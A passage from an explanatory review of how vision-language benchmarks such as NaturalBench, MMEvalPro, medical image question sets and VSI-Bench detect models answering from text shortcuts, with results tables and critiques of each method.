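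The loop was not well designed to remove such cues because any correct answer triggered a rewrite, whether the model had based its answer on the clip or guessed. Running the adversary models without the clip, and rewriting only the questions they still answered correctly, would have targeted text shortcuts more directly and left more valid questions unchanged.

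## NaturalBench and MMEvalPro: linked questions that must all be answered correctly

Test designers can also block text shortcuts without changing any options. They can ask the same question about two pictures that need different answers, such as a photograph of a boy reaching for a lemon and another of him reaching for a knife.

### One question, two pictures

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, built VQA v2 on this idea. In the original VQA dataset, "yes" was the right answer to 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a". This was because the question writers could see the photographs, and people rarely ask whether a picture contains something like a clock tower unless it does.

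For each question, the researchers found the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A crowd worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new photograph, and their most common answer became the key. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph. A question about the color of a banana, for example, is hard to pair because nearly every banana is yellow. In about 9% of cases, the new key was the same as the old one, so those pairs don't work as intended. The finished dataset has 1,105,904 questions about 204,721 photographs, according to the VQA website.

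Models trained on the old questions scored six to seven points lower on the new ones. MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA challenge, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and a model given only the questions fell from 48.2% to 41.4%.

HieCoAtt, another model of the time, gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. It answered 50.3% of the individual questions correctly, so it would have got both right in about 25% of pairs if its successes on the two photographs had been independent. This comparison is rough because the 50.3% includes questions without a second photograph. After training on the balanced data, HieCoAtt got both right in 17.7% of pairs.

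But the standard VQA v2 score still counts each question separately, so a model given only the questions could score 44.3% overall and 67.0% on yes/no questions after training on the balanced data. *Bridging Hidden States in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports 80.7% overall accuracy for a recent model, but this doesn't measure how often the model gets both halves of a pair right.

### How NaturalBench builds a group

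*NaturalBench* (2024) gives credit for whole groups of answers and automates most of the work of making them:

1. A program searches a collection of captioned photographs for confusing pairs. CLIP scores how well each of the two captions fits each of the two photographs, and the pair qualifies if a wrong match scores higher than a right one. For pairs from the Flickr30K collection, a second model, BLIP-2, also had to make such a mistake. This produced about 2,000 pairs, and annotators removed about 800 in which one caption fitted both photographs.
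2. GPT-4 reads the two captions, without the photographs, and writes two questions. The answer to the first is "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other, and the answers to the second are the other way round. Some groups use two options, A and B, instead of yes and no.
3. Two annotators look at the photographs and choose between the two possible answers and "Unanswerable". An item stays only if both choose the correct answer. One rejected question asked whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, which was true in both photographs.

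The English part of the benchmark has 7,600 items, or 1,900 groups of four. Annotation, including work on smaller sets in Chinese and Hindi, took around 500 hours at $14 an hour.

Unlike MMStar and MMMU-Pro, NaturalBench has no step for removing guessable questions, because a model that ignores the images already gets no credit under the paired scoring. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers from half of the benchmark, without images, and tested it on the other half. It scored no better than chance, whereas the same training raised its scores well above chance on earlier benchmarks. One reason is that some answers are correct more often than others in those benchmarks. Even in MMStar, "yes" is the correct answer to yes/no questions three times as often as "no".

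### What guessing earns

For the two photographs of the boy, the questions could be "Is the boy reaching for the lemon?" and "Is the boy reaching for the knife?" The correct answers are yes and no for the first photograph, and no and yes for the second.

NaturalBench reports three scores in addition to ordinary accuracy:

- **Question accuracy** is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for both images.
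- **Image accuracy** is the share of images for which it answers both questions correctly.
- **Group accuracy** here requires all four answers in a group to be right.

Someone who tosses a coin for each answer gets a whole group right with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%. The table compares this score, in percent, with those of three other ways of answering without understanding.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
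|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin each time | 50 | 25 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Always say "yes" | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore the image: "yes" to lemon, "no" to knife | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ignore the question: "yes" to photograph 1, "no" to photograph 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

All four strategies have the same ordinary accuracy. Group accuracy is zero for any model that ignores either the image or the question. Question accuracy well below image accuracy suggests that a model gives the same answer to a question even when the image changes.

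Shortcuts that use the image can still work. If the lemon appeared only in the first photograph and the knife only in the second, a simple object detector would get all four answers right. Choosing similar photographs makes this less likely and lowers scores considerably. When the researchers paired Flickr30K photographs at random and had GPT-4 write the questions in the same way, one version of LLaVA-NeXT got 86.0% of groups right, compared with 15.9% for the confusing pairs. GPT-4o got 72.5% right with random pairs and 38.3% with confusing ones. The all-or-nothing rule alone doesn't make a test hard, because two random photographs usually differ so much that recognizing the main objects is probably enough.

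### How models and people did on NaturalBench

The researchers tested 55 models and a separate group of three people. The last column of the table is accuracy to the fourth power, the expected group accuracy if a model were equally likely to get each question right and its errors were unrelated. All figures are percentages.

| | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy | Expected from unrelated errors |
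|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (smaller version) | 56.2 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 90.4 |

The weaker models often gave the same answer to both photographs, which the pairing is meant to catch, so they scored lower than they would have if their errors were unrelated. BLIP-2 scored below random guessing.

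For o3, the prediction is almost exactly right. The model trails people by 37 points on group accuracy but by only 11 on ordinary accuracy, mostly because group accuracy counts the same errors differently. o3 may still tend to repeat answers. Some groups are harder than others, which concentrates errors in fewer groups and raises group accuracy, and this could cancel out the effect of repeated answers.

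The choice of photographs could put some models at a disadvantage, because the Flickr30K pairs are ones that CLIP confused, and LLaVA-1.5 and many other models process images with a version of CLIP. The effect seems small, though. Of three models built on the language model Qwen2-7B, Molmo scored 26.7% with a CLIP image encoder, while LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL scored 28.8% and 29.1% with other encoders.

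Newer small models have not clearly improved. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. InternVL-3.0-8B had the highest ordinary accuracy, at 79.8%, about the same as the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B in the table. Its successor, InternVL-3.5-8B, scored 71.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0%, compared with 78.7% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do, and neither do those for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from 2025.

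### Correcting the bias towards one answer

NaturalBench attributes much of the failure to a preference for certain answers, such as "yes" or "B". Normally, the answer to which a model gives the higher probability is taken as its response. To test for the preference, the paper instead chose "yes" only when its probability exceeded that of "no" by more than some threshold, and adjusted the threshold for each group until the model answered "yes" twice and "no" twice.

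The table shows group accuracy in percent with this correction and two others. One uses a single threshold for the whole benchmark. The other divides each answer's probability by the probability the model gives it without the image, which is meant to remove any preference that comes from the text alone.

| Model | Uncorrected | Single threshold | Adjusted for text preference | Threshold for each group |
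|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 14.4 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 49.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 28.6 | 28.7 | 33.2 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 40.5 | 40.7 | 37.6 | 75.6 |

The correction behind the high scores in the last column uses information that a model would not normally have, namely that exactly two of the four answers are "yes". There are only six ways to choose those two, so guessing now succeeds one time in six instead of one in 16. Adjusted for chance, GPT-4o's score still improves from 0.37 to 0.71. Some of that improvement may have nothing to do with bias. If a model without any preference answers "yes" three times because of a single slip, the correction forces one of those answers to change, which may fix the slip.

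A general preference for "yes" explains little, because a single threshold would have corrected it. The preferred answer seems to depend on the question and the pair of photographs, much as the preferred option letter varied between questions in Zong and colleagues' reordering tests. GPT-4o gave both correct "yes" answers a higher probability than the two incorrect ones in about three quarters of the groups. The difference between the photographs often shifted its probabilities in the right direction, but not enough to change its answer.

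Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, found similar evidence inside two open models. They used 20 labelled examples per answer to find the parts of each model whose activity best separated the answers, then chose each answer by a vote among those parts. Group accuracy rose from 27.0% to 35.1% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 28.5% to 32.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Part of the failure therefore seems to occur when the model turns what it has detected into an answer, although the labelled examples also gave the method information about the task.

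More recent models still often fail to change their answer when the picture changes. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) took photographs in which the object asked about was present, then had Gemini 3 replace it with something else. Six open models correctly answered "yes" for 93–99% of the original photographs. After the replacement, they still answered "yes" for between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B). Qwen3-VL-8B went from 99% to 34%, so it could get at most about two thirds of these pairs right.

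### MMEvalPro adds the steps behind the answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues' *MMEVALPRO* (2025) links questions that test different things. The researchers took 2,138 multiple-choice questions from MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with pictures. For each one, graduate students wrote a perception question about something in the image and a knowledge question about a fact or rule needed for the solution. Two people who had not written the questions checked each triplet. The main score, genuine accuracy, is the share of triplets in which a model answers all three questions correctly.

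In one triplet, the figure shows triangle ABC. The lines that halve its angles at B and C meet at point O.

- **Original question:** If angle A is 110°, what is angle BOC? The options are 135°, 140°, 145° and 150°.
- **Perception question:** How many triangles are there? The options are 2, 3, 5 and 7.
- **Knowledge question:** How is angle BOC related to angle A? The options include 90° plus half of angle A, and 180° minus half of angle A.

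The angles at B and C add up to 70°, so their halves add up to 35° and angle BOC is 180° − 35° = 145°. The figure contains two triangles, ABC and OBC, and the correct rule is that angle BOC equals 90° plus half of angle A.

GPT-4o correctly answered 145° and used the right rule in its working. But it counted five triangles, and on the knowledge question it chose 180° minus half of angle A, which would make the angle 125°. It therefore gets no credit for the triplet.

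The wrong rule shows that GPT-4o was inconsistent, because it had just used the right one. The miscount matters less, because the text of the original question gives everything needed to calculate the angle. A model can therefore solve it properly without counting triangles or seeing the figure.

### How the gaps changed

The table gives averages over the three source benchmarks, in percent. The third column is the accuracy on all 6,414 questions counted separately.

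| | Original questions | All questions | Genuine accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 31.3 | 29.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o without images | 53.0 | 42.0 | 8.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 13.9 |
| InternVL-1.5 | 67.6 | 63.2 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 63.3 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 61.4 | 64.6 | 31.2 |
| People (graduate students) | 72.7 | 80.3 | 62.9 |

Huang and colleagues report that the best vision-language model trailed people by 8.0 points on the original questions and by 31.7 on the triplets. The 8.0-point gap is GPT-4o's, but InternVL-1.5 scored higher on the original questions and trailed people by only 5.1 points. The gap between the best vision-language model and the best text-only model grew from 14.6 points on the original questions to 23.1 on the triplets.

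The triplets also corrected an odd ranking. GPT-4o without images beat LLaVA-1.5-7B with images on the original questions, but LLaVA did better on the triplets.

Blind retention can separate the effect of the new questions from that of the scoring rule. Without the image, GPT-4o kept 0.65 of its margin over chance on the original questions. That falls to 0.38 when all the questions are scored separately, mainly because the perception questions are hard to answer without the image. Requiring all three answers to be correct lowers it further, to 0.20. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from the new questions, and the rest from the stricter scoring.

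People found the added questions easier than the originals, as one would expect if the added questions cover steps in the solution. They averaged 72.7% on the originals, 87.6% on the perception questions and 81.9% on the knowledge questions. GPT-4o's scores varied less, at 64.7%, 66.0% and 61.6%. It may have had other ways to reach the original answers, including memory, since those questions were already public and the added ones were new. Or it may have been bad at the basic steps and made up for it with background knowledge.

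People who answered one question in a triplet correctly were also more likely to answer the others correctly. On the MMMU triplets, they got 80.7% of the perception questions right overall, and 93.6% when they had answered the original correctly. GPT-4o's figures were 63.1% and 63.3%, so a correct answer to the original was almost no evidence that it had read the image correctly. Huang and colleagues interpret such results as a sign that people think consistently and models don't, but the human figures combine people with different levels of knowledge. Someone who knows the subject will tend to get all three questions right, and that alone would create a correlation between the answers that a single model can't show.

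All the models in the table are from 2024 or earlier, so these gaps may look quite different for current ones.

### Shortcuts or ordinary slips?

An all-or-nothing score also falls because of errors unrelated to shortcuts. A model that uses no shortcuts but gets a random 5% of questions wrong would get 86% of triplets and 81% of groups of four right. With 10% wrong, those figures fall to 73% and 66%. People lost points this way too, getting 72.7% of the original questions right but only 62.9% of the triplets.

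Mistakes in the answer key also add up within a group. If 2% of the keys in NaturalBench were wrong, a perfect model would fail about 8% of the groups. People scored 92.1%, so the share of faulty groups can't be much higher than 8% unless people's answers happened to match the wrong keys.

MMBench's rotation rule has less of this problem because it repeats the same question, so a model that can reliably answer it passes every time. Each linked question adds a new chance of error. A low group score is therefore weak evidence of shortcuts until we compare it with accuracy on the individual questions. The same is true of other group scores, such as Video-MME v2's.

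That comparison supports the shortcut explanation for the weaker models on NaturalBench, because they scored clearly below what unrelated errors would produce. It gives much weaker support for GPT-4o on MMEvalPro. Multiplying GPT-4o's accuracies on the three kinds of question, separately for each source benchmark, predicts an average genuine accuracy of 28.4%, close to the actual 30.1%. Its low score mostly reflects how many individual questions it got wrong, and the all-or-nothing rule doesn't show why it got them wrong.

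## Medical image questions: swapped distractors, swapped images and missing images

A medical image question usually comes with a case history, and the patient's age, symptoms and test results can suggest a diagnosis without the image. This makes it hard to tell how much of a model's score comes from the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), researchers at Microsoft tested this in five ways, using questions from two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM).

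### Removing the image

The first experiment was an ordinary blind test, which removed the images from 1,141 JAMA questions and 743 NEJM questions. If a question needs the image, a model that relies on it should drop to chance or decline to answer, but its score need not fall if the case history is enough.

The researchers then hand-picked 175 NEJM questions that require the image. Random guessing would score 20%. The table gives percentage scores with and without images.

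| Model | JAMA, with / without | NEJM, with / without | 175 questions that need the image, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 / 74.9 | 80.0 / 65.0 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80.5 / 78.4 | 75.9 / 66.5 | 58.9 / 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 / 68.9 | 66.9 / 37.3 | 46.3 / 3.4 |

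GPT-5 lost less than four points on JAMA. The small drop is due more to the questions than to GPT-5, because the clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study considered JAMA mostly solvable from the text.

The 175 selected questions are a better test. Four of the models scored 34–38% on them without the image, and GPT-5's blind retention was 0.38. The paper attributes this to text patterns that the models have learned. The models may also have remembered published questions, or the patient's history may have made the right diagnosis more likely without confirming it.

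GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often refused to choose an option, as GPT-4V probably did on MMStar. GPT-4o's 43-point drop therefore doesn't mean that it used the images more than GPT-5, which lost 29 points.

### Reordering and replacing the options

The next two tests changed the answer options of the same 175 questions. Reordering the options checks whether a model favors certain positions or has memorized the original order. A model that reads the image should choose the same answer wherever that answer is listed.

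Replacing distractors tests whether models rely on clues in the original options. In one version, the researchers replaced a distractor with the word "unknown". In others, they replaced between one and all four distractors with new ones. The table gives percentage scores without and with the image.

| Model | Original | Reordered | One "unknown" | Two replaced | All four replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
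| GPT-5 | 37.7 / 66.3 | 32.0 / 70.9 | 42.9 / 71.7 | 29.2 / 73.7 | 20.0 / 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 / 67.4 | 33.1 / 70.3 | 45.7 / 69.7 | 35.4 / 73.7 | 17.1 / 92.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 37.7 / 61.7 | 31.4 / 64.0 | 34.3 / 67.4 | 27.4 / 70.9 | 20.0 / 89.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 33.7 / 58.9 | 33.7 / 55.4 | 42.3 / 61.1 | 32.6 / 68.6 | 17.1 / 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 / 46.3 | 0.6 / 46.9 | 4.6 / 53.7 | 2.3 / 54.3 | 2.3 / 84.0 |

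The effect of reordering is weak evidence of a shortcut. GPT-5's score without the image fell by 5.7 points, which is ten questions, and o4-mini's didn't change. Most scores with the image rose slightly, and the paper suggests that models used the image more once the text cues were weaker. With 175 questions, chance could easily produce rises of that size.

When a question needs an image and the image is missing, "unknown" is arguably the right response. But four of the five models scored higher when "unknown" was an option, three of them by five points or more. This would happen if they ruled it out and guessed among the other four options. By the usual calculation, GPT-5 can answer 22% of the questions without guessing. If it guesses the rest with a one-in-four chance of being right, it should score 41.6%, close to its actual 42.9%.

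When all four distractors were replaced, the models' scores without the images fell to about chance. If the models had been inferring the right answers from the case histories, they should still have been able to do so, unless the new distractors fit the histories equally well. Much of the earlier margin over chance therefore probably came from the original options, either because the models recognized them or because some were poor distractors.

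With the image, replacing the distractors instead raised GPT-5's score, to 90.9%. The paper interprets this as further evidence that vision matters more when shortcuts are weaker. A simpler explanation is that the new distractors were easier to rule out by looking at the image. The paper describes them as "plausible" in one place and as a weakening of the options in another. Under either explanation, the 71-point gap between GPT-5's scores with and without the image is strong evidence that it used the image, though perhaps only to find the option that roughly matched.

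### Making a distractor correct

The last of the five tests kept the text of 40 NEJM questions but replaced each image with one that supports a distractor, which became the correct answer. This targets answers that a model has learned to associate with the question or its original image. A model that uses the new image should change its answer and score about as well as before, while one that ignores it will repeat its old answer, which is now wrong if it was right before.

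| Model | Original image (%) | Swapped image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 71.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 41.7 |

The four stronger models lost 24 to 34 points, too much to attribute to chance even with only 40 questions. GPT-4o's five-point gain could easily be luck. All five models stayed well above 20%, so the new image often changed their answers.

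The paper attributes the drops to reliance on shortcuts, but the case history may partly explain them. It still describes the original patient, and if it fits the old diagnosis better than the new one, a doctor might hesitate too. The new images may also be less typical, and models may have seen the original ones in training. Clinicians' scores on the swapped questions would help separate these explanations.

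### Why a swap tells more than a missing image

On an unaltered question, the case history and the image usually lead to the same answer, so a correct choice doesn't show which of them the model used. After a swap they lead to different options, so the model's choice shows which one it relied on. Removing the image creates no such conflict, and it puts the model in an unusual situation where its score depends on whether it guesses, refuses or gives a default answer.

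*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested models on Italian medical questions after replacing the images with blank ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9%, while the accuracy of three other models fell by only 2.4% to 8.5%. GPT-4o may have used the images more, or it may have guessed less often without them.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, compared the two methods directly. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a certain finding was present. They then swapped each X-ray for another patient's, once with the same correct answer and once with the opposite answer. The same-answer swap shows how often a model changes its answer for no good reason, and the opposite-answer swap shows whether it changes its answer when it should.

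The table covers questions that a model had originally answered correctly.

| Model | Answers changed, same correct answer (%) | Answers changed, opposite correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med always answered "yes", whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer had stayed the same as when it had changed. The other three models clearly used the images, yet they kept about half of their answers when the opposite answer had become correct. Some of these errors come from misreading the X-rays, because none of the three is very accurate on these questions.

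Removing the X-rays was less informative. When the researchers showed the three models random noise or a photograph of a cat instead, the models said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Their accuracy on those questions therefore equalled the share whose correct answer was "no", and did not measure how well they read X-rays. Gemma mostly declined to answer, often replying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

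Even if a model changes its answer correctly when the image is swapped for one with the opposite answer, that doesn't prove it used the relevant finding. The two patients differ in more than one finding, so the model could be responding to a tube or to another disease that often accompanies the one in question.

### Describing images that nobody sent

A model can also answer a question about an image it was never given. Asadi and colleagues call the answer a mirage if it describes the missing image without expressing any doubt. They wrote 200 open-ended questions about nonexistent images, in 20 categories, and had GPT-5 check whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

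All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for a license plate number, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and Texas as the state. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. A standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised most models' rates to 90–100%. In another experiment, the researchers falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. It diagnosed diseases far more often than it said the image was normal, and melanoma and heart attack were among its most common diagnoses. Because the prompt claimed there was an attachment, these rates don't show how often this would happen after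 a failed upload in an ordinary chat.

Newer models still do this, according to *Hearsay* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and a Claude model among others. The Claude model diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time when the prompt mentioned a "skin mole", but refused every time when the prompt mentioned a "skin lesion".

A model that doesn't detect that the image is missing also doesn't refuse to answer, so its score without images is a better guide than GPT-4o's 3.4% to how much the text reveals about the answers.

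### Blind scores on MMMU-Pro and two medical benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues tested leading models on six benchmarks with the images removed and the prompts otherwise unchanged. The table covers the three benchmarks for which they also report how many questions each model answered correctly. MedXpertQA-MM contains expert-level medical questions, and MicroVQA is about microscope images. The last column gives the scores after a cleaning procedure described below. All scores are percentages. The retention figures use a chance level of 24.9% for MMMU-Pro, which the team ran with four options, and 20% for the others.

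| Benchmark | Model | With images | Blind | Blind retention | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 0.35 | 72.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 0.45 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 0.57 | 68.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 0.31 | 52.3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 0.52 | 41.1 |
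| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 0.64 | 39.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 0.25 | 23.2 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 0.57 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 0.57 | 22.1 |

MMMU-Pro had filtered out questions that open text models could answer, but stronger models still got nearly half of the rest right without the images. The filter may have worked for the models of 2024 but not been strict enough for later ones.

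Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. The paper says that every model scored more points without images than it gained from having them. The counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, where it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

All these blind scores come from tests that omitted the images without saying so in the prompt. When the prompt instead stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

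Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model assumes an image is present, it can draw on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind scores, which fits this idea. But telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing may just have made it more cautious or less thorough.

### A text-only model tops a chest X-ray benchmark

Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *ReXVQA*, a set of about 696,000 four-option questions about chest X-rays, by having GPT-4o write them from radiologists' reports without the images. They reported that MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, scored 83.8% on 200 cases, while the best of three radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, scored 77.3%.

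Asadi and colleagues then took Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA's public training set. On the private test set, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored the human readers by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations describing X-rays it had never received.

The questions must therefore contain patterns that carry over from the training set to the test set. Some of these patterns probably arise as they did in SWAG, because the correct answers come from real reports while GPT-4o made up the distractors. Pal and colleagues list seven automatic checks on each question, for things such as format and medical accuracy, but none tests whether the question needs the image.

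The result undermines the claim that a high ReXVQA score shows expert-level reading of X-rays. It does not show that MedGemma or any other vision-language model used these patterns, since the small model had 100,000 examples to learn them from. Lotfinia and colleagues found that a model could outscore radiologists with an even simpler shortcut. On 80 X-rays that all contained the finding in question, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "yes", while three radiologists scored 59% to 81%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two of the radiologists scored 82% and 86%, and no model scored above 73%.

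### Removing every question that a model answered blind

To compare models more fairly, Asadi and colleagues propose a form of adversarial filtering called B-Clean:

1. Run each model on the whole benchmark with the images silently omitted.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model to find more guessable questions and remove those as well. The team skipped this step.
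4. Run the same models on the remaining questions with the images.

With three models, this removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA. Much of that would have happened by luck, because at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option ones. Adding more models would remove more questions. The paper warns that the high removal rates don't necessarily mean the questions are bad.

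The remaining questions are also unusually hard. Every model answered them wrongly from the text, so the text is more likely to mislead. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below chance, on the remaining MicroVQA questions. Faulty answer keys also become more common. If 4% of MicroVQA's original keys were wrong and no model matched them, those 42 questions would make up 17% of the 240 that remain.

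GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The two models finished 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM, which is too close to say which is better. The loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more notable than the changes in rank. Some of that lead may have come from answers that didn't need the image, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had the higher blind score.

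### Should a medical question be answerable without its image?

Doctors are supposed to use the case history, so a benchmark of clinical judgment would be unrealistic without one. In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, physicians diagnosed about 40% of cases correctly from the text alone and nearly 79% with the images. GPT-4o improved from about 71% to 85%. Its smaller gain may mean that the images helped it less, but it also had less room to improve because it started with more knowledge or memorization. A high score without images is a problem mainly when someone uses the benchmark as evidence that a model can read scans.

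How much the text reveals about the answer also varies widely between subjects. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten domains, so an average over several benchmarks is a poor guide to any one of them.

A high score without images doesn't show that a model ignores the image when it has one. A model can get an answer from the patient's history and confirm it from the scan. GPT-5.1 still got 67.1% of the cleaned MMMU-Pro questions right, though all three models had failed to answer any of them correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they don't claim that models never use images.

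The opposite kind of test removes text. Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026), in *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology*, deleted the background information from 208 medical school exam questions. ChatGPT-5.1 still scored 75.5%, which would be hard to do without reading the images.

These results are compatible with the failures on swapped images. A model may read a scan well enough when nothing contradicts it but still follow the case history when the two disagree. Training may encourage this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* points out that if the training images add little to what the questions already reveal, a model that ignores the images will make almost as few training errors as one that uses them. More training on the same kind of data would not correct the problem.

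## VSI-Bench: finding guessable questions by training on the test

A model can learn from patterns in the test itself, as the small text-only model trained on ReXVQA did, but an ordinary blind test doesn't measure this. VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, has many such patterns because its questions follow templates. For example, 953 of the questions are about an object's longest dimension and differ only in the object's name.

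Brown, Yang and colleagues measured how much a model can learn this way in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, first published in November 2025 and revised in October 2026.

### Training on four fifths of the questions

Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, works as follows:

1. Divide the benchmark's questions into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers in four of them.
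3. Let the trained model answer the questions in the fifth part.
4. Start again from the untrained model with a different part held out, until every part has had its turn.

Every question thus gets an answer from a model that has not trained on it. It also gets a bias score, which is higher the easier its answer is to predict from the text. For the benchmark as a whole, the main result is the gain from training:

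gain = score on held-out questions after training − score of the same model before training

Subtracting the untrained score removes most of the effect of prior knowledge, since a model that can already name the capital of Nebraska gets that question right both before and after training. The difference still includes gains from patterns that exist only in the benchmark, because those help only after training.

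For example, some questions in CV-Bench, an image benchmark that also uses templates, ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. In 64 of them, one of the objects is books, and the books are closer in 60. A model couldn't infer this pattern from general knowledge about books, but a model trained on four fifths of the 64 questions, or about 51, can learn it and get most of the other 13 right by always choosing the books.

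| Benchmark | Questions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Indoor videos, from templates | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | Counting, position, depth and distance, from templates | 13.1 |
| MMStar | Image questions, already filtered for guessability | 5.4 |
| Video-MME | Videos of many kinds, no templates | 4.1 |
| MMMU | College-level questions, no templates | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench marks multiple-choice answers right or wrong, but half of its eight tasks ask for a number and give partial credit. *ReTAC* (2026) explains the partial-credit rule, called mean relative accuracy. The rule compares the error with ten limits, from 5% to 50% of the true value in steps of five percentage points, and the score is the share of limits that the error falls within. An estimate that is 22% off falls within six of them and scores 0.6.

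Results on MMMU show why the gain from training on the test is useful. GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but training on the test didn't help Qwen2-7B. Brown and colleagues conclude that models succeed on MMMU without images because of what they already know. As a check, they removed the 100 questions, out of 900, on which training had helped most. The gap between a vision-language model's scores with and without images grew from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range they got by removing questions at random.

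MMMU may still have patterns to learn. Four fifths of its 900 questions is only 24 for each of its 30 subjects, which may be too few for the model to learn them. The gain from training also doesn't measure shortcuts that the model uses without training, such as picking the odd one out, because these raise the scores both before and after training.

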